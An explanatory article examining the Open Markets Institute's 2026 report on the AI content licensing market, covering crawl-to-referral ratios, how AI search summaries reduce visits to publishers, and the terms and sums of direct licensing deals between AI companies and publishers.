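# The Open Markets Institute's report on the AI content licensing market

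## The report and the market it describes

*Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths: Mapping the AI Content Licensing Market* is a 2026 report by Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., that campaigns against corporate monopolies. It covers the young market in which AI companies pay news publishers and other creators for permission to use their work. Radsch and Montoya conclude that this market has structural flaws that it will not correct by itself. They also warn of "content cannibalization", their name for AI systems destroying the income that pays for the content those systems need.

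The report came out in April 2026, according to *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI, Cloudflare, and the Future*, a notice on the Open Markets Institute's site. The Capitol Forum, a news service that covers competition policy, interviewed Radsch about the report on May 5. The Brookings Institution and Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, both carried summaries on June 9.

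### From a web page to an AI answer

For about twenty-five years, publishers and search engines had an unwritten agreement. Publishers let search engines copy and index their pages for free, and search engines sent them readers in return. A visit through a link on another service is called a referral, and publishers earn money from it by showing advertisements or selling subscriptions. AI answers undermine this arrangement because readers may not need to open the publisher's page.

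In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch gives the example of a small-town reporter who finishes a story about the local school board one evening. The newspaper puts the story on its website, and within hours it is visited by an AI company's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. The crawler should first read robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the file receives the page like any other visitor. The Open Markets Institute said in its announcement of the report, *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, that AI bots bypass such restrictions at a rate of 12.9%, up from 3.3% six months earlier.

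Some AI companies argue that robots.txt does not bind an AI agent that opens a page on a user's behalf, since the user could have opened it too. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch rejects this argument because the company supplies the agent and earns subscription or advertising money from it.

Keeping out a crawler that does not comply voluntarily requires recognising it and refusing the connection. Cloudflare, whose network handles about 20 percent of internet traffic according to Radsch, offers publishers tools for this. The tools can also distinguish crawlers that gather training data from those that index pages for search, so a newspaper can block the first kind and still appear in search results.

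If the crawler gets the school board story, the AI company may use it for training. A model is built by training it on very large amounts of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a document, and the computer compares the prediction with the real words and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the next prediction will be better. One story among many millions changes those numbers very little. The model does not ordinarily keep a copy that it can look up, although models sometimes memorise passages. Training stops at some date, usually months before the public gets the model. Radsch recalls that when ChatGPT first appeared, nobody could ask it about anything after 2021.

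A model has no information about events after its training ended. AI companies fill that gap with retrieval, also called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For example, a parent might ask a chatbot whether a school is closing, the morning after the vote. The system searches for the newspaper's story and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model writes a two-sentence answer, perhaps with a link below it. The newspaper gets a referral only if the parent clicks. Otherwise the AI company has the reader, even though the newspaper paid for the reporting.

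A content licence is a contract that lets an AI company use content in specified ways for a price. The parties must agree on which uses it covers (training, retrieval, showing excerpts), how long it lasts, and how the content reaches the buyer. In Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*, Roberts, an executive at the magazine publisher People Inc., describes multi-year deals as "all you can eat", meaning the buyer has full access to whatever the contract covers, in a form that is faster and more useful than crawling. Microsoft's marketplace instead pays when it retrieves a piece of content. Either arrangement is worth more to the seller if the buyer can't take the pages without a licence, so People Inc. blocks every bot that is not on a permitted list. Roberts says this blocks tens of millions of access attempts a day.

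The uses that buyers pay for have been shifting away from training. Rob Kelly, who keeps a log of public deals, explains why in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Radsch and Montoya object to treating training and retrieval as separate goods. They argue that retrieval is useless without a model that can read the retrieved material, and that publishers' work helped build that model.

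### The authors and their institute

Radsch directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty, the part of the institute that produced the report, and has a background in journalism and digital rights, including many years at the Committee to Protect Journalists. Montoya is a senior reporter and policy analyst at the Center with a background in business, finance and technology, according to Common Dreams' author page, *Karina Montoya*. The Center dates from 2019. In May 2026, a few weeks after the report appeared, it became the Center for Media and Digital Governance. In *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now The Center for Media*, the Open Markets Institute said it changed the name because the problem had spread from advertising and media markets to cloud computing, AI and data.

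The parent institute is a little older and grew out of a dispute with Google. Its head, Barry Lynn, had worked at New America, another think tank, which let Lynn go in 2017. Lynn described this as censorship by Google. Morris (2017), in *'Censored' by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*, acknowledged that Lynn might be a principled crusader and added that Lynn was "clearly a canny PR strategist".

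On Idealist's *Open Markets Institute* page, the institute's staff openly describe their work as an effort to "expose and reverse the stranglehold that corporate monopolies have on our country". According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Open Markets* grant page, their reasoning is that an ideological shift over the past forty years exposed consumers and suppliers to uncompetitive prices, closed markets to newcomers and concentrated political and economic power. The Center argues in its older statement of purpose, *Center for Journalism and Liberty*, that government has a fundamental part in structuring news markets, so that neither the state nor a few private actors control what journalists publish. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that the largest technology companies should "absolutely" be broken up, but that fixing the licensing market cannot wait for that.

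All of this is relevant to how the report moves from describing the market to forecasting its future, though it doesn't make the description wrong. A market with a few rich buyers, secret prices and many unpaid suppliers looks to an anti-monopoly researcher like the early stage of capture. Someone with more faith in competition might think the same market, now about three years old, is still forming, and knowing who signed which deals isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

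The Open Markets Institute's *Funders and supporters* page rules out corporate sponsorship and lists donors who have given more than $10,000. The top band, $1 million or more, includes an anonymous donor and the Knight Foundation, which finances journalism projects and paid for the Center's first three years. The next band, from $500,000, also includes an anonymous donor. Radsch (2024), in testimony to Oregon legislators, said that the institute takes no government money either, and called it "a rare independent voice" for that reason. Outsiders can only partly check that claim because of the anonymous gifts. The institute has also received money with a commercial connection, from a fundraiser run by the Proton Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the company behind Proton Mail, a competitor of Google's Gmail. The fundraiser brought in a little over $1 million for ten groups, so the institute's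 share was probably modest.

### How Radsch and Montoya gathered their evidence

The research took about two years. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that it started when the institute came across TollBit and ProRata, two startups that wanted to connect publishers with AI companies. Radsch and Montoya then held more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing startups. Every couple of months, the institute convened a working group of publishers from several countries and organisations that support journalism, and invited the startups' founders to explain what they were selling.

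Talking to founders and publishers is a good way to learn how a new trade works. Founders know what their companies charge and how their software counts a use, while publishers know what AI companies offered and what they refused to disclose. If several publishers who do not work together describe the same obstacle, it is very likely real.

Interviews of this kind are much weaker evidence of how common anything is. Radsch and Montoya did not draw a random sample, so their interviews cannot establish the share of publishers with a deal or the usual price of one. The institute's description of whom it consulted does not mention AI developers, the buyers in this market, who might have explained low offers quite differently from disappointed sellers. In the Brookings essay, Radsch writes that startup founders confirmed that publishers lack information about how AI systems use their work. This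 is probably true, but the founders' business is supplying that information, so one would expect them to confirm the need for it. The same caution applies to the comparison of click rates for publishers with and without deals, which rests on data from TollBit, as Price (2026) notes in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*.

Radsch also had a view before the research ended. The institute's announcement lists an October 2024 essay titled "AI Needs Us More Than We Need It", which is close to the argument about publishers' leverage that Radsch drew from the finished report in 2026. Advocates often work this way, and it does not necessarily make the findings wrong, but the interviews were not a blind test of the thesis.

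Most of the market is also private, which would have hampered any researcher. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a running count by the newsletter Media and the Machine, had listed 91 public deals by June. It cites a former Meta dealmaker's estimate that there may be 50 to 100 unannounced deals for every public one, which would mean 4,550 to 9,100 unannounced deals. This is one person's guess and may be far off, but even a tenth of that number would exceed the number of public deals.

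### Three tiers and three flaws

Radsch and Montoya divide the market into three tiers. The top tier consists of direct deals, which are confidential contracts between one large AI company and one publisher, usually a publisher with a national or global name and the means to sue. According to Price's summary of the report, OpenAI has about 35 such agreements. The middle tier consists of marketplaces and related services, more than a dozen companies that handle access, measurement or payment between many publishers and many AI companies. They include startups such as TollBit, ProRata and ScalePost, and much larger firms such as Microsoft and Cloudflare. The bottom tier is everyone AI companies do not pay: local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, most publishers in languages other than English, and individual journalists.

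Outside testimony supports the report's account of the top of the market. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026), Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School described licensing for training as largely confined to high-profile news sources and companies like Getty Images that can bundle a lot of content. A British study is more optimistic. According to Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026), the study describes the licensing market as established for both training and retrieval, and projects that the number of active publishers will almost double within the year. The two accounts are compatible because the number of active publishers could still be small after that increase.

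The line between the middle and bottom tiers is harder to draw than the map suggests. In the Brookings essay, Radsch writes that small and specialised outlets are "effectively absent" from the market. But on the call with The Capitol Forum, Radsch was arguing that a market plainly exists, and said that thousands of publishers use the new marketplaces, including a Danish collective with 99 percent of that country's publishers. Both statements can be true only if many publishers that join a marketplace earn little or nothing from it. That may well be the case, but then income defines the bottom tier better than membership does.

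The market has also changed since April. In October, Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, saw signs that the big direct deals were slowing while buyers began to pay for content that appears in AI answers. In November, Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, reported that Yahoo had become the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers a shared way to be paid when AI search uses their content.

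In its announcement the institute speaks of "three major structural flaws" and does not list them. A reconstruction from Radsch's essay and interview gives these:

- The same companies stand on both sides of the market. They take readers away from publishers with AI products and also control services through which publishers might earn the money back, a position that Radsch calls the publishers' "double bind".
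- Prices and uses are hidden. The contracts are confidential, and a publisher cannot see how often an AI system draws on its work, so it negotiates without knowing what it is selling.
- Most publishers are outside the market or earn nothing in it.

The list could be drawn up differently. A heading in the Brookings essay refers to three tiers and only one structural problem. In the same essay, Radsch discusses at length a fault that might deserve its own entry, the practice of pricing content by the traffic a publisher has lost.

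The institute lists five remedies: licences set by law, collective licensing and bargaining, compulsory disclosure of deal terms and data use, technical systems that trace answers to their sources and pay accordingly, and rules that bring in local and independent media.

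## How AI answers reduce visits to publishers

Search engines used publishers' pages and sent publishers readers in return. This exchange depended on results pages showing little. A reader saw a headline and perhaps a line or two of text, and had to open the page for anything more. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, such a visit not only brings in advertising and subscription income but also lets the publisher collect data about its readers, who may remember its name and come back.

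AI answers give readers information before they click through to a publisher's site. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary links. When a parent searches for the result of a school board vote, Google's model writes a few sentences from pages that Google has crawled, and the parent reads them and leaves without clicking a link. A chatbot doesn't show a page of search results, so the parent won't come across a newspaper that the answer doesn't cite.

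Some of these answers don't reduce visits to publishers. The parent might have learned the result from the headline alone, or might not have searched at all. The size of the loss depends on what readers would have done without the AI answer, and most of the figures people cite, including several in the report, don't measure that.

### Where the crawl-to-referral ratios come from

Radsch and Montoya describe the imbalance using the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends back. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that Google's ratio started at 2 to 1 and is now somewhere between 13 and 16 to 1. According to Price, the report puts the ratio at 369 to 1 for the AI search company Perplexity, about 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI and about 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic.

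Most of these figures seem to come from Cloudflare in the spring and summer of 2025. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave the 2 to 1 figure on CNBC on May 21, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Prince was describing Google ten years earlier, around 2015. Radsch applies the figure to Google's beginnings, and in the Brookings essay to the turn of the century, but Prince's remark doesn't support those earlier dates.

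Prince put Google's ratio at 6 to 1 in late 2024, 15 to 1 by May 2025, and later 18 to 1 in The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince sees trouble ahead for the open web*. Cloudflare's public statistics page, Radar, gives different figures of 3.8 in January 2025, 22.5 in April and 5.4 in July. PPC Land points out that Cloudflare has never reconciled the two sets of figures. Radsch's 13 to 16 is a reasonable middle value, but the figure for a single month can be about a third of that.

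The report's Anthropic figure, 73,000 to 1, probably dates from around June 2025. Belson and Rhea's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, which introduced the Radar metric, gave Anthropic's ratio as 70,900 to 1 for the week of June 19 to 26. OpenAI's 1,700 is probably from the same period, since Prince was quoting 1,500 at the time. The source of Perplexity's 369 is unclear. Cloudflare's figures for Perplexity were 54.6 in January 2025, 194.8 in July and 118 in early August, so the report's number may come from someone else's measurements, using a different method.

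Anthropic's ratio has since fallen sharply. Newscontroller (2026), a blog that relayed Cloudflare's numbers in April, reported ratios of 8,800 to 1 for Anthropic and 993 to 1 for OpenAI. In June, AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026) put Anthropic below 2,000 to 1, down from a peak above 600,000 in February 2025, while OpenAI had stayed between 800 and 1,800 throughout. When the report was published, its most striking number was therefore about ten months old and roughly eight times the current value. PPC Land says Cloudflare linked an earlier part of the fall to Anthropic's chatbot Claude gaining web search with clickable links.

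Old figures remain in use. Prince was still citing 70,000 for Anthropic in June 2026, in Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026). Cloudflare released a new dashboard the following month, and the range quoted for it, 118 to nearly 50,000, matches the figures Cloudflare had published for Perplexity and Anthropic in August 2025.

The ratios can be expressed in money by assuming one million fetched pages and a publisher that earns $10 in advertising per thousand visits.

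| Company and source of the ratio | Pages fetched per visit | Visits returned | Advertising income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, about 2015 (Prince) | 2 | 500,000 | $5,000 |
| Google, Radsch's lower figure | 13 | 76,923 | $769 |
| Google, Radsch's higher figure | 16 | 62,500 | $625 |
| Perplexity, the report | 369 | 2,710 | $27.10 |
| OpenAI, the report | 1,700 | 588 | $5.88 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | 993 | 1,007 | $10.07 |
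| Anthropic, the report | 73,000 | 14 | $0.14 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 8,800 | 114 | $1.14 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 (upper limit) | 2,000 | 500 | $5.00 |

Anthropic's improvement is very large as a ratio but amounts to only about five dollars. The report's data are out of date, but its argument that no publisher can survive on the visits chatbots send back still holds.

### What the ratio mixes together

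The table gives income per crawl, not income lost. A company's ratio of crawls to visitors can double because it crawls twice as much, without publishers losing any readers. Something like this may have happened at Google. TollBit (2025) found that after Google expanded AI Overviews to more than 100 countries in October 2024, its crawler fetched 34.8 percent more pages from TollBit's partner sites, and crawls per visitor rose by 24.4 percent. If both figures cover the same sites and weeks, Google was sending those sites about 8 percent more visitors than before.

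Training crawlers are a bigger source of confusion. Cloudflare counts all of a company's crawlers together, and Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* attributes nearly 80 percent of AI crawling in mid-2025 to training. Crawling for training data produces no visits, however well the chatbot cites its sources, because there is no reader to show a link to. Fortune (2026) reports that training crawlers make up a shrinking share of AI-driven traffic, which the security firm HUMAN estimates at 67.5 percent.

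TollBit avoids the problem by counting only the pages that AI services fetch in real time to answer a question, which is a much fairer measure of the visits AI answers send to publishers. The rate was still low in the second quarter of 2025, at one visit for every 135 fetches. TollBit compares this with Google's ordinary results, where users click 8.6 percent of the time on average across the top ten positions. The comparison is rough, since a chatbot may fetch a page and never display the link, or fetch it once and show the link to many people.

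Some visits also go uncounted. A website learns where a reader came from through the Referer header, which the reader's browser sends when it requests a page. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that Claude's app does not send this header, and they believe other companies' apps do not either. Their ratios may therefore be too high, by an amount they cannot estimate.

Finally, Cloudflare's headline figures cover websites of every kind and can be far off for publishers. When Cloudflare narrowed the data to news and publications, the companies' figures differed much less. On TollBit's sites, which are mostly publishers, 100 crawls by Google brought 454 visits in the second quarter of 2024 and 312 a year later. The later figure is about three visits per crawl, roughly fifty times as many as a ratio of 16 crawls to 1 visit implies. At TollBit's later rate, a million crawls would earn $31,200 on the assumptions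 above, against $625 in the table. TollBit's figures still move in the same direction as Cloudflare's, with a steep fall of nearly a third in one year.

Cloudflare and TollBit, the two companies that measured the ratios, both have a commercial interest in the results. Cloudflare offers tools for blocking and charging crawlers, and a publisher who sees a ratio of 73,000 to 1 is more likely to buy a crawler-blocking product than one who sees 2,000 to 1. Its *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights* presents a dashboard that includes the ratio. TollBit runs a marketplace, and in *State of the Bots* its founders argue for licensing revenue immediately after giving the referral figures. Search Engine Land complained that this first TollBit report had no methodology section. None of this makes the numbers false, and Belson and Rhea disclosed the main defect in their figures.

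### The 0.04 percent and the $2 billion

According to the report, AI services account for 0.04 percent of publishers' external referrals. That figure almost certainly comes from TollBit, which measured 0.042 percent in the first quarter of 2025. The same TollBit document gives 0.102 percent for the second quarter, so the share had more than doubled long before the report appeared. According to 9to5Google, the analytics company Chartbeat has since found that ChatGPT's referrals to publishers grew by more than 200 percent over 2025, though all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1 percent of the total. For the world's 1,000 largest websites, Perez (2025), in *AI referrals to top websites were up 357% year-over-year in June*, reported 1.13 billion visits from AI platforms in June 2025, compared with 191 billion from Google.

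The share is tiny by every measure. It also leaves out AI Overviews, because a click on a link in one of those summaries counts as a visit from Google. The 0.04 percent figure therefore excludes the AI service that probably diverts the most readers from publishers.

The other figure is a loss of $2 billion a year. When The Capitol Forum asked about it, Radsch attributed it to "industry estimates" that compare referrals with digital advertising. It most likely comes from a forecast by Raptive, a company that sells advertising for about 5,000 independent creators' websites. Search Engine Land's *Google SGE could cost publishers $2 billion in ad revenue* covered the forecast when Google's summaries were still a trial called Search Generative Experience. Raptive estimated the advertising revenue that publishers would lose from the drop in search traffic it expected the new results page to cause.

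Search Engine Land reports an expected drop in visits of 20 to 60 percent, while Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google’s AI-generated search results* reports one of up to 25 percent. If income falls in proportion to visits, an annual loss of $2 billion from a 25 percent drop implies that search visitors had been bringing in $8 billion a year. At $10 per thousand visits, that loss equals 200 billion visits a year, slightly more than Google sent to those 1,000 largest websites in a single month.

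If Raptive is the source, the $2 billion figure is a prediction made before the product's general release by a company whose income depended on the outcome. Radsch cites it as a loss already happening. The real figure could easily be higher, and a Raptive executive told Digiday after the release that the estimate was perhaps at the "very low end". The Open Markets Institute's announcement gives the figure only as "billions", which is easier to defend.

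### What readers do when a summary appears

Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* provides better evidence than any of these figures. In a field experiment with more than 1,000 users, AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by about 39.8 percent. The summaries did not make people more satisfied with their searches, which weakens the argument that they are a better service.

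How much traffic publishers lose depends on how often a summary appears. According to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), researchers estimated in July 2025 that about 20 percent of Google searches showed one. If the cut applies only to those searches, and they would otherwise have produced as many clicks as any others, publishers would lose about 8 percent of their clicks from Google. Under the same assumptions, they would lose 20 percent if half of all searches showed a summary.

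Observational data also suggest that AI summaries reduce clicks. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time. It also cites data from the analytics company Similarweb showing that the share of news searches ending without a click rose from 56 to 69 percent, which means the share that led to a click fell by about 30 percent. Neither finding isolates the effect of AI as an experiment can, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short text can answer, and some of those searches would have ended without a click anyway.

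Google search referrals to publishers tracked by Chartbeat fell by 34 percent, according to AllMind AI's automated digest *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*. The falls were 60 percent at small publishers, 47 percent at medium ones and 22 percent at large ones. Yet total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) describes this as normal for a year without major elections, and says direct visits and clicks between pages of the same site made up for some of the lost search traffic. The two figures are consistent if search supplies only part of the audience. For example, a site that gets a fifth of its page views from Google would lose about 7 percent of its total views if those referrals fell by 34 percent.

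Readers can reach large publishers by typing in their names or through their apps and mailing lists. Small publishers depend more on new readers discovering them, and AI companies mostly do not pay these publishers.

TollBit's partners did somewhat worse than Chartbeat's. They numbered about 400 sites, according to Buttle (2025), *AI bots appear to be replacing human traffic on publisher websites*. Page requests from humans fell by 9.4 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports a 1 percent rise in the third quarter and a 5 percent fall in the fourth. The loss over the three quarters was about 13 percent, some of which may be seasonal.

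Blocking AI crawlers does not seem to bring readers back. According to PPC Land's summary of the April 2026 version of *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), publishers that blocked them lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and the drop also appeared in a panel that tracks human browsing. Zhao and Berman attribute the drop mainly to readers no longer seeing the publisher's name in AI answers. If they are right, chatbots send publishers some readers who don't appear in referral counts, because they notice a newspaper in an answer and visit it directly another day. The estimate isn't very settled, since an earlier version of the paper had large publishers losing 23 percent of monthly visits.

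### Google's reply

Google maintains that the total number of clicks from its search results to websites is roughly stable, and that the clicks are of better quality because fewer people go straight back to the results. Chartbeat's figures don't necessarily contradict the first claim, although AllMind AI's digest treats them as doing so. Google is describing clicks to the whole web, including forums, shops and videos, while Chartbeat measures publishers. The experiment found fewer clicks per search, but the total can still be stable if people search more often.

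After a 34 percent fall in visits, better clicks would make up for the lost income only if each remaining visit brought in about 52 percent more. Readers who stay longer may see more advertisements or subscribe more often, but it would take evidence from publishers' accounts to show an increase of that size.

MediaCat's *Publishers paying the price for Google's metamorphosis* calls Google's reassurance a fantasy and cites notes from an October 2024 strategy meeting, which were disclosed in a court case. Nick Fox, who became Google's head of search that month, listed three possibilities: search holds up, it loses traffic to Google's own chatbot Gemini, or it loses traffic to ChatGPT. Fox considered losing traffic to ChatGPT the worst outcome and wanted to support the move to Gemini. The notes show that Google was preparing for people to move from search to chatbots, which is bad for publishers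 because chatbots send them few readers. They don't show whether clicks from search had fallen.

### Losses that began before AI answers

Newspapers were in decline well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Failing to Save the Press*, a law review article, reports that annual newspaper advertising revenue in Western Europe fell from about $27 billion in 2000 to $9 billion in 2021, and that about 3,000 American newspapers closed between 2005 and 2024. Social media was also sending fewer readers. Radsch wrote in 2024 that referral traffic had already been declining since Facebook gave news a lower priority.

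Search was also changing before AI Overviews. According to Prince's figures, Google went from 2 crawls per visitor to 6 between about 2015 and late 2024, and AI Overviews existed for only the last few months. The Brookings essay mentions one older cause, the text snippets and photographs that Google took from publishers to fill its results pages. Comparing today's traffic with that of 2015 therefore attributes the effects of a decade of other changes to AI, and early 2024 is a better starting point. The institute's announcement also links the collapse in traffic to continuing layoffs in journalism, but newsrooms had been shrinking for nearly twenty years by then, and none of the click studies measures employment.

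## Direct deals between AI companies and large publishers

Publishers that lose search visitors can try to recover some of the lost revenue by charging AI companies to use their work. The largest publishers do this through direct deals. Every contract is different, but many terms recur. Rob Kelly, whose log of deals is the source of much of what outsiders know about them, described the usual terms in Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* after tracking 44 deals.

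### What a contract contains

Most deals combine a fixed payment with one that rises with use. The fixed part gives the publisher predictable income even if the AI company rarely uses its articles. Suppose a contract pays $1 million a year plus one cent for each answer that draws on an article. Fifty million such answers would add $500,000. Only the AI company can count them, though, so some publishers also demand usage reports or a live dashboard.

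The balance between the two parts varies a lot from deal to deal. Time's chief operating officer has said that much of the magazine's AI revenue is variable. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, signed a deal with Amazon based entirely on usage, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). People Inc. sold Meta several years of access for a flat fee, so it presumably earns nothing extra if Meta's assistant uses its recipes more often.

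AI companies may pay publishers partly in forms other than money. News Corp's deal with OpenAI includes credits for OpenAI's technology, which probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. The Media Copilot reports that Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a request-a-quote button inside the AI's answer, so a user looking for a plumber can become a sales lead for Yelp.

The contract must also specify how the AI company may use the content. A publisher can sell training rights as a single delivery of old material, as the academic publisher Wiley did when it received $23 million for access to books it had already published. Retrieval rights require a continuing supply of new articles, usually through a live feed. Display rights cover what the user sees. The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI, for example, provides for summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT's answers. Publishers can also exclude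 some of their content, as News Corp did when it kept its book publisher HarperCollins and its news database Factiva out of its deal with OpenAI.

Kelly found contracts lasting from two years (the Associated Press and OpenAI) to six (Shutterstock and OpenAI). Most are non-exclusive, so People Inc. can license the same articles to both OpenAI and Meta. Nearly all are confidential. The Associated Press reportedly has a clause that lets it reset its terms if another publisher gets a better deal from OpenAI. To use the clause, the agency would have to find out the terms of the other publisher's deal itself, unless its own contract requires OpenAI to disclose them.

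### Which sums are public

The best-known figures are based on very different kinds of evidence. Price takes the figures in the first, third, fifth and sixth rows below from Radsch and Montoya's report.

| Publisher and buyer | Sum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | $250 million over five years | Press report |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Press report |
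| The New York Times and Amazon | About $20 million a year | Press report |
| The New York Times and Google | $100 million | Kelly's log |
| People Inc. and OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | Probably an estimate from company remarks |
| Thomson Reuters, several possible buyers | $33 million | Company disclosure |
| Wiley, buyer not named | $23 million, once | Company disclosure |
| Informa and Microsoft | Over $10 million at first, then recurring payments to 2027 | Company disclosure |

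The companies disclosed none of the largest sums themselves. Both News Corp figures come from The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, so they are probably close to the truth. Accounts differ on whether the deal could be worth more than $250 million. The Journal wrote that it could, while Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian publisher Man of Many, says "up to" $250 million in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026).

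The People Inc. figure seems to rest on a single remark. An executive at its parent company said that licensing revenue in the third quarter of 2024 was about $4.1 million higher than a year earlier, and that the OpenAI licence accounted for most of the increase. Four such increases would total $16.4 million, which is close to the reported sum but doesn't establish $16 million as a minimum.

Outside estimates of Thomson Reuters' total AI revenue differ, even though the company is listed and discusses that revenue. Its finance chief told investors about $25 million of AI licensing revenue, and Kelly estimates another $40 million from unexplained jumps in three earlier quarters. The combined $65 million is about twice the $33 million in Radsch and Montoya's report, perhaps because the figures cover different periods.

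Meta entered the market late. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that it signed seven multi-year deals in December 2025 with publishers including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today. The publishers have said little about the terms, but some of the money has begun to appear in their accounts.

### How much the income matters

People Inc. is the clearest case of a publisher gaining AI income as its other income shrinks. In the third quarter of 2026, its main websites had 26 percent fewer visits than a year earlier and its digital advertising revenue fell 8 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*. Licensing revenue rose 49 percent to $52.7 million, about 13 percent of its $409.9 million in total revenue.

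That line includes Apple News and other partners, so the AI companies' share is smaller by an unknown amount. OpenAI's reported fee would come to about $4 million a quarter, or 1 percent of revenue. Licensing revenue grew by about $17 million while total digital revenue grew by $5 million, so without the licensing growth, digital revenue would have fallen by about $12 million. The licensing growth did not offset a $25 million fall in print revenue.

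USA Today Co.'s accounts look similar. In the first quarter of 2026, its "other" digital revenue, which includes AI deals, rose from about $15 million to $33.75 million, according to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain*. Total digital revenue rose by about $13 million, so the rest of its digital revenue fell by about $6 million. The company's executives warned that AI income would be "lumpy or unpredictable", and its finance chief called the first quarter's contribution particularly strong. Daniel Kurnos, an analyst at The Benchmark Company, said it was too early to know whether licensing would work out as USA Today Co. and People Inc. hope.

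Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million a year, or $5 million a quarter. That is less than 1 percent of the Times's third-quarter revenue, which was $768.5 million according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026). *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026), an article on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation, reports that the Times spent $3.8 million in the same quarter on its generative AI lawsuits against other companies. That is about three-quarters of what Amazon pays it each quarter.

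Kelly thinks revenue is the wrong comparison. A publisher has already paid for the articles, so a licence costs it very little, and Kelly calls the income "gravy". On that view, Amazon's $5 million should be measured against the Times' quarterly operating profit of $121.9 million, which makes it about 4 percent. The $50 million a year that News Corp gets from OpenAI might exceed what most of its individual publications earn. This is a fair correction, but it omits the advertising income a publisher may lose. If licensed articles help a chatbot keep readers away from the publisher's site, part of the fee only replaces that income.

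A direct deal can greatly improve the finances of a small company with unusual material, but few local newspapers have such material to sell. CuriosityStream, which owns a large library of factual video, made a profit of $4.8 million in the third quarter of 2026 as its AI licensing revenue rose 35 percent (Griffith, 2026, *CuriosityStream Shares Jump 25% as AI Licensing Drives Q3 Profit*).

### What buyers want now

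Kelly's log had grown to 99 deals by September 2026. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training, and by Kelly's current count roughly 40 to 50 percent emphasise it. The real fall may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a contract can include training rights without emphasising them. Announcements can also omit contract terms, so The Washington Post and The Guardian may have licensed training even though their announcements do not mention it.

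Crawling data support the idea of a shift from training to retrieval. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls on TollBit's partner sites fell by about 15 percent while fetches for retrieval rose by about 33 percent, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*. People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, told investors that AI companies have already crawled the available sources and now value new information, though he has a financial interest in that view because his company sells new information. Kelly doubts that training is finished, because people record more of the world every year.

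The change is good for publishers in one respect, because AI companies will keep needing new reporting, whereas they may never need to buy an archive again after training on it. For example, Davies points out that Meta's assistant Muse gets questions about local news, sports and politics in every country it enters, and Meta has so far responded by paying publishers, including Le Monde in France.

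It is harder to tell whether large deals are slowing down, as Pachal suspected in late October. In June, Tobitt still described the list of deals as growing regularly. Recent additions included the Brazilian newspaper Folha, which settled a lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company.

Kelly's log weakly supports Pachal. It listed 44 deals when the newest big one was The Washington Post's, from April 2025. It listed 91 by June 2026 and 99 in late September. It grew by a little over three deals a month at first and by between two and three a month during the summer. The difference is small, the log mixes large deals with minor ones, and Kelly may have added some older deals late.

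Davies reported on November 30 that Condé Nast had signed a multi-year deal with Meta. The company's chief executive had told staff about the deal before leaving in early November, so the two sides may well have signed before Pachal's article came out, and the deal may not be evidence against a slowdown. Large deals can evidently exist for weeks before the public hears of them, so a slowdown would take just as long to become visible.

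### The traffic advantage of having a deal

Publishers hoped that deals would bring readers as well as money, since many contracts provide for links and logos in AI answers. In the Brookings essay, Radsch writes that publishers with deals initially had much higher click-through rates than those without, but that this "deal premium" had "essentially evaporated" by the fourth quarter of 2025.

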